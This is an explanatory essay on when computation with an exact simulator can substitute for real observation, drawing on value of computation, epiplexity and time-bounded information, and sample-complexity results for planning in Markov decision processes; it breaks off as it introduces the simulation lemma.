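# Simulators and known rules: how far computing can replace observation

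## Problems short of facts and problems short of computing time

A decision can be hard because facts are missing, or because the consequences of known facts take too long to work out. A doctor who does not know which bacterium a patient carries needs a laboratory test, and thinking longer about the symptoms will not replace it. A chess player sees every piece and knows every rule but is still often unsure who is winning. Decision theorists and computer scientists have studied how the two problems are related since the 1960s.

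A problem is *information-limited* when more observation would improve the decision and more computing on the same facts would not. It is *computation-limited* when the known facts settle the answer but working it out takes too much computing. A *simulator* is a program that, given a situation and an action, returns what happens next, and it is *exact* if it always matches the real process. An exact simulator can turn the first kind of problem into the second, because anyone who has one can learn what an action leads to by running the program instead of trying the action. Programs that play Go or chess get their training data this way, in whatever quantity their makers will pay for, but robots and doctors mostly cannot learn this way. How far computing can replace observation varies greatly between fields, but the example of a small bet is enough to state the question exactly.

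### A bet on the millionth digit of pi

Suppose a ticket costs £2 and pays £10 if the millionth digit of pi after the decimal point is a 7. A bettor who has not worked out the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, and so gives 7 a probability of 0.1. The expected payout is therefore £1, which is less than the ticket price, so the bettor should decline.

Now let the bettor compute the digit before deciding. One time in ten it comes out as 7, and the bettor buys the ticket and makes £8. Otherwise the bettor declines and makes nothing. That averages £0.80, against nothing for declining straight away, so the calculation is worth up to £0.80. (The digit is a 1, as University of Exeter's *Pi to more decimal places than you will ever need* records, and the ticket would have lost. The same page counts 99,800 sevens among the first million places, so 0.1 was a fair guess.)

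Suppose the same bet is instead on a ten-sided die that somebody has already rolled in a locked room. The probability is still 0.1, the ticket is still a bad buy, and learning the result is still worth £0.80. But the bettor can learn the result only by looking at the die, since no amount of computing would reveal it.

Finally, suppose the "die" is a program that prints a digit, and the bettor has both its code and its seed, the number it starts from. The odds and payoffs are the same as for the die in the locked room, but computing is worth £0.80 again, because the bettor can run the code with that seed to find the result instead of having to look.

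The calculation is worth at most £0.80, so whether it pays depends on what it costs. MacTutor's *A chronology of π* dates the first computation of a million digits of pi to 1973, when Guilloud and Bouyer did it on a CDC 7600. *computerbytecapetown`s y-cruncher* (2017), a hobbyist's entry on the processor speed record site HWBOT, reports computing 25 million digits in about a second and a half on a desktop chip. Over those 44 years the bet on pi went from hopeless to trivial, but the bet on the locked room got no easier.

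A case in cryptography resembles the program with a seed. A US standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, rests partly on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer and re-implemented the procedure to check it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so anyone who guesses the generator can try every starting time and compare the output with the published seeds. Before this discovery, the best available story, retold in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had scrambled a joke sentence that nobody could later remember. Solinas died in 2023, and the answer seemed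 to be lost. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and nobody has found the rule that picked among them. One more calculation might reveal it, or the choice may have left no trace.

### Probabilities that move without new data

Until somebody computes the digit, 0.1 is clearly the probability to give a 7 in the bet on pi, but standard probability theory makes that number an error. The theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what is already certain, and probability 0 to everything that contradicts it. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so by this rule the probability of a 7 was 0 even before anyone computed it.

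In a 1977 essay, the British statistician I. J. Good called such a number a *dynamic probability*, meaning a probability that changes through calculation, with no new data. His main example was chess. The rules fix the result of best play from any position, so a player with unlimited time would have no uncertainty about it. A real player might glance at the board and give White perhaps a 60 per cent chance of winning, then look four moves deeper, find a defence for Black and lower the estimate to 40 per cent, even though the position on the board is the same.

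Before the calculation, the bettor expects to end up at certainty with probability 0.1 and at zero with probability 0.9, so these shifts average out to the original 0.1. Sezener's *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) states the general rule that, on average, a calculation leaves the expected value of each option unchanged, while the expected value of the best option stays the same or rises because the choice can be made after the answer is known.

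Good also suggested early on that a chess program might learn by playing against itself. Arthur Samuel's program for the simpler game of checkers, built at IBM in the 1950s, already learned partly this way, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Training a program on games against copies of itself is now called *self-play*. Part of its appeal is that the opponent is always about equally strong, so a small change in strategy affects the results, whereas a program that won every game would learn very little from another win.

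### What a calculation is worth

In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out how much a person should pay for a piece of information: the expected payoff of deciding with it, minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. This is the *value of information*. Two years later James Matheson applied the same reasoning to calculations, and Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess, according to the history in Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a general theory around 1990, and the quantity became known as the *value of computation*. For a single calculation *c*, after which the decision follows at once, it is

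$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a m_a(\text{after } c)\big]-\max_a m_a(\text{now})-\text{cost}(c)$$

where $m_a$ is the expected payoff of action *a*. For the bet on pi the middle term is zero, because declining pays nothing, and the first term is 0.1 × £8. Put "looking" in place of *c* and the same formula gives the value of opening the locked room.

Under the formula, a computation has value only if it can change the decision. If the ticket cost £12, computing the digit would be worth nothing, because the ticket would lose £2 even if the digit were a 7. The answer to "is it a 7?" would still carry the same amount of information, about 0.47 bits. Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that a program that always picks the most informative calculation may obtain an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

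A calculation that is worthless alone can be valuable when combined with another. Suppose (it is not true of pi) that a bettor could find out with little computing whether the digit is odd. If it is, the chance of a 7 rises to 0.2 and the £2 ticket only breaks even, so the bettor has gained nothing. Now suppose a second calculation can show whether the digit is above 5. An odd digit above 5 is a 7 or a 9, and the ticket is then worth £3 more than it costs. This happens one time in five, so the two calculations together are worth £0.60, although a bettor who considered only the first would see no reason to run it.

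Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) address the same difficulty in a more serious setting in *Learning to select computations*. An emergency manager has time to run only a few simulations of an approaching tornado before deciding which cities to evacuate. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, while two or more would be. They argue that the value of running a simulation lies between its value if the manager had to decide right after it and the value of perfect information, which means knowing everything relevant.

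That upper limit also restricts how much calculation is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that the best procedure runs, on average, no more calculations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each calculation. If each step costs a penny, the best procedure for the bet on pi takes at most 80 steps on average. Some runs may take much longer, because in close cases the results stay evenly balanced.

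### A simulated trial as an observation

Sezener separates *empirical uncertainty*, which comes from having too little data, from *computational uncertainty*, which comes from processing the available data too little. In his example, a robot about to return a tennis ball can use its sensors to take more readings of the ball's position and speed, or it can use the readings it has to run its physics model further into the future. Either would narrow down the right swing. Most real problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. A robot with an excellent model but only one blurred camera image would benefit from taking another picture.

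The same mathematics can describe a shortage of facts and a shortage of computing time. In the model that Hay and colleagues use, each action has an unknown frequency of success, which a program estimates by simulating the action repeatedly. If the program initially treats all frequencies as equally likely, its estimate after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so six wins in eight simulated games give 0.7. A statistician who tested eight real items from a factory batch would use the same formula. If the alternative is an action whose value is already known, and each simulation reduces the payoff by a fraction *c* of a win, running more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations is never worthwhile. For example, the limit is 247 simulations when *c* is 0.001.

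Treating simulated trials as equivalent to real ones assumes that both have the same success rate. If the simulator is wrong, and an action that works half the time in the world works 70 per cent of the time in the program, more trials will bring the estimate closer to 0.7. The estimate will look more certain, and nothing in the count will reveal the error. Simulated trials are therefore exactly equivalent to real ones in Go, but for the tennis robot the equivalence is only as good as the physics model.

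Simulated trials are better than real ones for exploring moves that look bad. Hay and colleagues contrast them with the bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler facing several slot machines. Every pull is a real action with a real cost, so the gambler has reason to avoid machines that look bad. In a simulator, a disastrous move usually takes the same computer time as a brilliant one, so a program can look closely at moves it will probably never play, in case one is better than it seems. Search programs that borrowed their rules from the bandit problem therefore explored too little.

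### What a complete simulator has to supply

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning to play a game or drive is mostly a search for a good one. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead for which a decision's consequences matter. When nobody can write down the rules, a program can learn an approximation of them from recorded data. Researchers call this approximation a *world model*.

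A simulator can replace experience completely only if it supplies the rules of change, the starting state, the behaviour of other agents and the way outcomes are scored. All four are available for Go. The rules fit on a page and determine the next position exactly. The board starts empty, and the state at any later moment is fully visible, provided the record includes earlier positions, since the rules forbid certain repetitions. The only other agent is the opponent, and a program can fill that role by playing against itself. Scoring requires only counting. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, needed nothing from outside the computer once it had these.

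A hospital ward meets none of these conditions. Nobody has rules that predict a patient's condition tomorrow from today's condition and a dose. Doctors can't see most of the starting state, so they infer it from a few blood tests and what the patient remembers. Other agents include the patient, who may stop taking the tablets, and colleagues who change the treatment overnight. The score should reflect survival, pain and the patient's own wishes, but people disagree about how to weigh them. Even a simulator with perfect physiology would choose the wrong treatments if its score were wrong.

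The kitchen is a more awkward case because the rules are, in a sense, known. Pans and cups obey ordinary mechanics. But in 2018 Chelsea Finn, who trained robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that simulations provided the basic physics but missed the details of contact between surfaces, so a robot still needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Simulators have improved since, but the underlying problem is harder to solve, because friction depends on grease, wear and the exact shape of a thread, and somebody has to measure these before any program can use them. Small errors in the starting state can also grow quickly. The research group AI Impacts calculates that a pinball whose position is known to the width of an atom becomes unpredictable after about 12 bounces. A robot that keeps checking and correcting its grip can tolerate such errors because it only has to predict a short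 way ahead, but it could not rely on a plan that had to work 12 bounces ahead.

### Why real experience is scarce

The distinction between problems short of facts and problems short of computing time matters mainly because real trials are slower than simulated ones. A treatment whose effect shows after six months takes six months to test. A hospital can enrol more patients at once, but it cannot make them recover faster. A Go program can play thousands of games at once, each in far less time than two people would need.

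Real trials also cost money and can do damage, which limits what people can observe. Nobody prescribes a dose they believe to be harmful just to see what happens, so hospital records contain very little about bad doses. Cars produce plenty of data on ordinary driving but hardly any on the moment before a crash. A policy most needs practice on rare and dangerous cases, but real experience supplies those last. Tuisov's theory draws the same boundary formally. It covers steps that affect the result only through the final decision and the resources they use. It excludes any step that itself changes the outside world, such as giving a patient a drug, even if the doctor learns something from it.

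We also can't return the real world to an earlier state and try something else. A doctor who gives a patient one antibiotic never sees what another would have done for that patient at the same time. Randomised trials get around this by giving different treatments to large groups and comparing the averages. But they take hundreds or thousands of patients to answer a question that we could settle with an exact simulator by returning to the saved state and trying the other drug.

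## Theory: can computing add information?

Everything a program receives from an exact simulator already follows from the simulator's rules, so by the standard mathematical definitions of information, the program learns almost nothing. In *Information, Processes and Games*, Abramsky (2016), an Oxford computer scientist, recalls an eminent physicist demanding to know how he could speak of information increasing in computation when Shannon's theory rules this out. Abramsky admits that he had no convincing answer at the time.

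The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the program that trains AlphaZero is short too. Yet the trained network consists of tens of millions of numbers, which take up megabytes and encode what it has learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where that information came from.

### Two inequalities

In Claude Shannon's theory, the *entropy* $H(X)$ of a random quantity $X$ is the average number of bits it takes to report its value. For a fair ten-sided die that is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The *mutual information* $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$, on average. Suppose $W$ is the die in the locked room and $X$ is a blurred photograph that shows only whether the result is odd. Then $I(X;W)$ is 1 bit. Let $Y$ be anything a program computes from the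 photograph without another look at the die. The *data processing inequality* is

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

No sharpening filter, however clever, can extract more than that 1 bit about the roll.

Shannon's theory covers only things that vary at random, which the rules of chess do not. For a fixed string of symbols $x$, mathematicians use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. The corresponding inequality is

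$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c$$

Here $f$ is a program that turns $x$ into $f(x)$, $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest version of that program, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on $x$. The proof is a program that prints $x$ and then runs $f$ on it. Suppose $x$ is the rules of chess and $f$ is the training program, including the seed for its random numbers. The trained network's complexity is then at most the combined length of two short programs plus a constant, however many megabytes the network fills.

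Both inequalities are theorems, so they hold for every method of learning. But neither accounts for the time computing takes. A ten-line program for the digits of pi counts as containing all of them, even for a bettor who has not run it and still assigns a probability of 0.1 to a given digit being 7.

### Information for an observer with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues measure information relative to an observer who can compute for only a limited time. Take some data $X$, a random string of $n$ bits, and a time limit $T$. A model $P$ is a program that can, within the limit, assign a probability to any such string and also generate strings with those probabilities. Anyone who has the model can encode the data in $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits, so that likely strings get short codes. But the recipient needs the model as well, and sending it costs its own length, $|P|$. The best model $P^\star$ makes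 the total as small as possible:

$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^\star|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)]$$

$H_T$ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that this observer cannot predict. $S_T$ is the *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure the observer can find and use. A string of $n$ coin flips has a time-bounded entropy of about $n$ bits and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the flips better than guessing. A string that alternates 0 and 1 is low in both. A long program is worthwhile for English text, because knowledge of spelling and grammar saves more bits than it takes to write down.

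With a time limit in place, a deterministic program can add information. A *pseudorandom generator* $G$ stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits that no fast test can tell from coin flips, except with a tiny advantage $\varepsilon(k)$. ("Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) If $U_k$ is the random seed and $c$ a constant, Finzi and colleagues prove that

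$$H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k))-H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(U_k)>n-k-n\,\varepsilon(k)-c$$

Stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and Shannon's entropy is still at most 256. The time-bounded entropy rises to almost a million.

The proof shows that any fast model that predicted the generator's output well could also be used to distinguish it from coin flips. To save $t$ bits on an $n$-bit string, a model must give it a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most $2^{n-t}$ of the $2^n$ possible strings can have a probability that high, and a string of coin flips is one of them with probability at most $2^{-t}$. If the generator's output were one of them noticeably more often, checking the model's probability would be a fast way to tell the output from coin flips, which the definition of the generator rules out. So a fast model can save only a bit or two on average. The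 argument assumes that such generators exist, as does most of modern cryptography.

How random something looks depends on what the observer knows and how much the observer can compute. The seeds in the US signature standard looked random, but somebody who knows the generator has only about 26 bits of uncertainty about them, the number of bits needed to specify one second in two years.

This theorem is about noise, however, and AlphaZero's megabytes are not noise. The generator's output has almost no epiplexity. The proven result for structure is much weaker. Finzi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, so doubling the length raises the guaranteed minimum by only a fixed number of bits. They also think it likely that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's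 own length by any amount, as the AlphaZero case requires, but they support this with experiments and have not proved it.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use them as the models. A network's *loss* is the number of bits it needs to encode each new token, or symbol, given its current predictions. As training goes on the loss falls, and the estimate of epiplexity adds up the excess over its final level:

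$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i)-\log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is a piece of training data, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ is the finished network. The formula gives the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss starts at 3 bits per token, falls in a straight line to 2 bits over a million tokens and then stays flat. The area is a triangle of 500,000 bits, or about 62 kilobytes of structure. The remaining 2 bits per token count as time-bounded entropy. The area is small for coin flips, because the loss never falls, and for an alternating string, because the loss falls almost at once.

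This shortcut is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A stricter method trains a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. This gives an actual code for the student, but usually takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. Both depend on the choice of network and training method, and another kind of program might find structure that these networks miss. I trust a ranking from either method more than a figure like 62 kilobytes.

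### Three rules on 64 cells

The experiment that best shows computing producing structure uses *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The 256 possible rules are numbered 0 to 255. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. For each of three rules, they estimated the information in 100 million tokens of these final rows.

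| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | The opposite of its left neighbour if the cell or its right neighbour is 1; otherwise a copy of the left neighbour | Close to the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Flipped if at least one neighbour is 1; otherwise unchanged | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the flips cancel out over an even number of steps, so 48 steps just move the row 48 places to the right. The networks found this quickly and had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Every cell in the final row depends on a long stretch of the starting row, and the networks found no shortcut. Rule 54 also produces complicated patterns, but they include small ones called gliders, which travel at a steady speed and collide in regular ways. A network that learns to recognise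 gliders and their collisions can predict much of the final row without working through every step. The networks' loss under rule 54 kept falling slowly during training, which is why the estimated epiplexity was high.

Specifying which of the 256 rules is in use takes only 8 bits, so nearly all the structure that the networks learned from rule 54 must have come from running the rule. But running rule 30 for the same amount of time produced noise, and running rule 15 produced a trivial shift, so computing time alone does not guarantee anything worth learning.

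A second experiment with rule 54 shows that knowledge of structure, such as gliders, can substitute for computing time. The task was now to predict 64 steps ahead, and some networks could write out 16 rows along the way, four steps apart. With little computing, these networks did worse than the ones that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computing, they suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and were just applying it. Similarly, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. The megabytes that AlphaZero learns substitute for this search, which would take too long to finish.

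Structure can also come from having to reason backwards. A mystery writer may pick the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from them. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with a random table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probabilities of the next symbol. A program used the table to print 512 symbols, and the researchers then hid part of the table. To predict well, a network had to use the visible part and infer the rest from the symbols it had seen. The networks learned to do both, although the program only looked up probabilities in the table. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

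### Earlier answers

Abramsky replied to the physicist that a computation makes the information the user wants explicit and throws away most of the rest of the input. He also argued that any gain is relative to a particular user. Going from 3 × 5 to 15 helps somebody who wants a product, while somebody who wants prime factors needs the reverse.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the user into a measure. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. The *predictive V-information* from $X$ to $Y$ is the improvement that $X$ brings to the best of those methods:

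$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

The V-information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$, where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when it predicts $Y$ from $X$, and $\varnothing$ means predicting without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Suppose an intercepted message reveals whether an enemy will attack, with both possibilities equally likely. The encrypted message carries almost no V-information for a reader who cannot break the code, but the decrypted message carries 1 bit.

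Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, argues that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two papers agree on the calculation but differ over what to call "information". Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits how the observer may predict but does not count the computation needed to find a good method. It also measures only how predictable the data are, not how much an observer has to learn to predict them.

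### New evidence, or better use of the old

A paper that also first appeared in January 2026 puts the emphasis on what computing cannot do. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a learner who wants to identify an unknown mechanism $M$ from observations $D$ and background knowledge $B$. Whatever the learner computes, its output $Y$ obeys

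$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;D,B)$$

They accept that computing helps the learner get closer to this ceiling. Imagine 1,024 closed boxes in a row, with a coin in one of them. The row fixes the coin's position completely, and that is worth 10 bits. But a learner who has time to open only $b$ of the $n$ boxes gains, on average,

$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits. That comes to 5.5 bits after 512 boxes and 10 bits after all of them. Zenil and colleagues call what a learner can extract within a given budget the *accessible information*. More computing can raise it as far as the ceiling, and only a new observation or experiment can raise the ceiling itself. A learner with a computation-limited problem is still below the ceiling, and one with an information-limited problem has already reached it.

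Information about which rule produced some data is different from the structure needed to predict that data, and this distinction can reconcile Finzi and colleagues, who write that computing creates information, with Zenil and colleagues, who deny it. Rows produced by Rule 54 can supply at most 8 bits about which of the 256 rules produced them, and nothing in either paper suggests otherwise. But a network may have to store far more than 8 bits to predict the rows without running the rule step by step. The 8-bit limit doesn't apply to this stored structure, which consists of the rule's consequences rather than an unknown fact.

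The papers also make claims about imitation that seem to conflict, but the hidden-table experiment fits both. Zenil and colleagues show that a model trained only to reproduce another model's output does best when it matches that output perfectly, so copying does not in itself steer the model toward improvement. Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner can pick up more structure than the source of its data contained. In the experiment, a perfect network would predict the symbols exactly as well as the true probabilities allow, but to do so it would need a method of inference that the source never used. Zenil and colleagues do not count self-play as pure imitation, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed however the policy changes.

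The mathematics of the two papers is compatible. Zenil and colleagues' account is weaker where it lists independent verification, alongside observation and experiment, as a source of new evidence. That is right for a second laboratory repeating a measurement, but doubtful for a proof checker. Running a proof checker is more like doing further computation than making an observation, because its result follows from fixed rules that the learner may already have.

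The distinction matters most when a simulator is used in place of a real system. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes training a risk model on simulated market crises. If the model sees only the simulated prices, it has to discover how forced selling drives prices down and triggers more selling. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply, although the rule 54 experiment suggests that this happens only if the model has time to run the code. Either way, the programmers' knowledge of real markets limits what the model can learn about them.

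Particle physicists rely heavily on simulation and encounter both its benefits and its limits. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out that simulating collisions gives a program access to consequences of a theory that it could not have derived directly. They also stress that no model can recover information a detector never recorded, and that training on simulated data amplifies any errors in the simulator. If the detector's resolution leaves an uncertainty of 5 per cent, reducing the statistical error to 0.1 per cent gains nothing.

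### Structure that is false or useless

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can extract from data, whether or not that structure is true of the world. Suppose a programmer mistakenly lets the knights in a chess simulator move like kings. A network trained by self-play would still learn megabytes of openings and tactics, and its loss curves might look much the same. Only a comparison with the rules of real chess would reveal the mistake. A rule book is enough to check a chess simulator, but checking a simulator of a hospital ward or a financial market requires observation.

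A high epiplexity also doesn't mean that the structure will help with a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first makes the moves harder to predict, because the network has to work out how the game could have led there, and the estimated epiplexity was higher. The researchers then trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks. The networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Nobody could have predicted which task would benefit from the epiplexity estimate alone, since it is just a number of bits.

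## Theory: what a simulator is worth to a planner

Reinforcement learning is the study of how programs learn to act from rewards. Researchers in the field ask how many simulator calls a program needs before its decisions come close to the best possible, and how much reward it can lose if the simulator is slightly wrong. These questions address whether a simulator helps anyone decide well, which counting bits does not show.

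Nearly all of this work uses the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made one after another. It has *S* states and *A* actions. A program that takes action *a* in state *s* receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), here between 0 and 1, and the next state is *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). For example, a pump controller that distinguishes 500 conditions and chooses between two speeds every second, earning up to 1 point each time, has 1,000 state-action pairs.

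A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps ahead has weight γ^*t*. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, and the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this sum the *effective horizon*. The *value* of a policy in some state is the discounted total it earns from there on average, so the pump's values lie between 0 and 100. The best achievable values satisfy an equation named after Richard Bellman:

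$$V^\star(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\star(s')\Big]$$

If all the probabilities are known, finding the best policy takes only computation. The planner starts with a value of 0 for every state, puts these values into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeats. When γ is 0.99, each pass cuts the largest remaining error by at least 1 per cent, so about 920 passes bring the pump's values within 0.01 of the exact ones. That takes roughly half a billion multiplications, or about a second on a laptop.

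Most simulators do not come with such a table. Given a state and an action, they return one possible next state, without its probability. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) point out in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that this gives a planner less than a full list of probabilities, but more than one long run of experience in which it cannot return to an earlier state.

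### Looking ahead from one state

Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so no program can work through all of them. Kearns and colleagues proved that a program with a simulator can choose well anyway. Their method, *sparse sampling*, deals only with the state the program is in now:

1. For each action, call the simulator *C* times from the current state.
2. Do the same from every next state that comes back, until the tree of possibilities is *H* steps deep.
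3. Give the states at the bottom a value of 0.
4. Work back up the tree. An action is worth its reward plus γ times the average value of its *C* sampled next states, and a state is worth as much as its best action.
5. Take the best action at the top, see which state follows, and start again from there.

With two actions, three samples of each and a depth of 2, this takes 6 + 36 = 42 calls. In general it takes about (*AC*)^*H* calls, regardless of the number of states, because step 4 needs only an average. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million people as in one of 3 million. Similarly, *C* samples estimate the average value of the next states about equally well whether there are ten possible next states or a trillion.

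Errors at the bottom of the tree travel upwards, but each level shrinks them by a factor of γ. If every average is within λ of the truth, these errors contribute at most λγ/(1 − γ) to the error at the top, and stopping at depth *H* adds at most γ^*H* times the largest possible value. A deep enough tree with enough samples can therefore reach any desired accuracy.

The difficulty is that the number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes 3.4 million calls, or a few seconds at a million calls a second. Looking ten steps ahead takes four months at the same rate. For the pump, with γ = 0.99 and an allowed loss of 1 point out of 100, the theorem's recipe requires a tree 1,513 steps deep and a number of calls with about 28,000 digits.

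Some of that is slack in the proof, but no method can remove the exponential growth in general. Suppose a path forks 40 times, and one of the 2^40 routes, picked at random, ends in a prize, with no hints along the way. On average a program has to try half of the routes, which takes six days at a million a second. With 60 forks it takes 18,000 years. The simulator is exact, so the problem is computation-limited, but it is still impractical to solve. The proof assumes that the program can only call the simulator and can't read its code, which might contain the prize's position.

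Most real problems provide some clues, before the end, about which choices are good. Kearns and colleagues suggest using these clues to estimate the values at the bottom of the search tree, instead of setting them to zero, so that a shallower tree is enough. AlphaZero's network supplies such estimates. Games like chess also need only one simulator call per move, because each move has only one possible result.

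### A billion steps

In a problem as small as the pump, a program can find a good action for every state at once. It calls the simulator *N* times for each pair of state and action, records how often each next state came up, and then solves Bellman's equation as if these frequencies were the true probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that this simple method needs about

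$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

calls in total to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in every state, leaving out constants and logarithms. No method can do better in the worst case. Their proof covers errors of up to 10 on the pump's scale, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to every possible error with slightly modified methods.

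For the pump, with ε = 1, the formula gives 1,000 / 0.01³, or a billion steps. A simulator running a million steps a second takes about 17 minutes. A controller learning on the real pump, at one step a second, takes about 32 years. If an error of 10 points is acceptable, the times fall to ten seconds and 116 days.

If a simulator of the pump already exists, the billion steps are computation, and a faster machine finishes them sooner. If the program first has to learn how the pump behaves, the steps are observations of the pump, and the only computation is the second or so needed to solve the equation afterwards.

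The number of samples grows with 1/ε² because halving a statistical error takes four times as many samples. The cube of the effective horizon, *h* = 1/(1 − γ), is less obvious, because a simple estimate gives a fourth power. In that estimate, the value of the next state can vary by as much as *h*, so *N* samples leave an error of about *h*/√*N* per step. Over *h* steps the errors add up to *h*²/√*N*, and keeping the total below ε would take *h*⁴/ε² samples per pair. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate overstates the uncertainty. The total reward never exceeds *h*, so its variance over a whole run is at most about *h*². Spread over *h* steps, this leaves a typical variation of only √*h* per step. The errors then add up to *h*√*h*/√*N*, which requires *h*³/ε² samples per pair.

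For the pump, the better argument lowers the bound by a factor of 100. The first bound of this type, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1999, grew with the seventh power of the horizon. Under that bound, the pump would have needed 10^17 steps, which would take more than 3,000 years even in the simulator. Better methods and sharper proofs cut that to 17 minutes on the same simulator.

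The number of calls to a simulator can also overstate how much computing is needed. If the simulator's code contains the probabilities, the program does not have to run a million separate trials of the same action in the same state. It can draw at random how many of the million end in each next state. *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting model follows exactly the same distribution as one built from separate trials. For the simulated pump, half a million such counts would replace the billion steps, but a real pump has no equivalent shortcut. A programmer who can see the probabilities could solve Bellman's equation directly, so the shortcut mostly helps people who study how learning methods behave without the probabilities.

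A program can also plan well with a poor model. If the pump had a million conditions instead of 500, the formula would still require only 10,000 samples per pair for an error of 10 points. Those samples could reach at most 1 per cent of the possible next states, so the learned model would give the rest a probability of zero. The policy would still be within 10 points of the best, a feature of the result that Agarwal and colleagues stress. As in sparse sampling, the planner needs average values, which take far fewer samples to estimate than the individual probabilities.

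### When the simulator is slightly wrong

So far every sample has come from the true process. Now suppose the model's predictions for a single step are off by at most δ in *total variation*, meaning the probability it assigns to any event is off by at most δ. Kearns and Singh worked out the consequences in 2002 in a result now called the *simulation lemma*.

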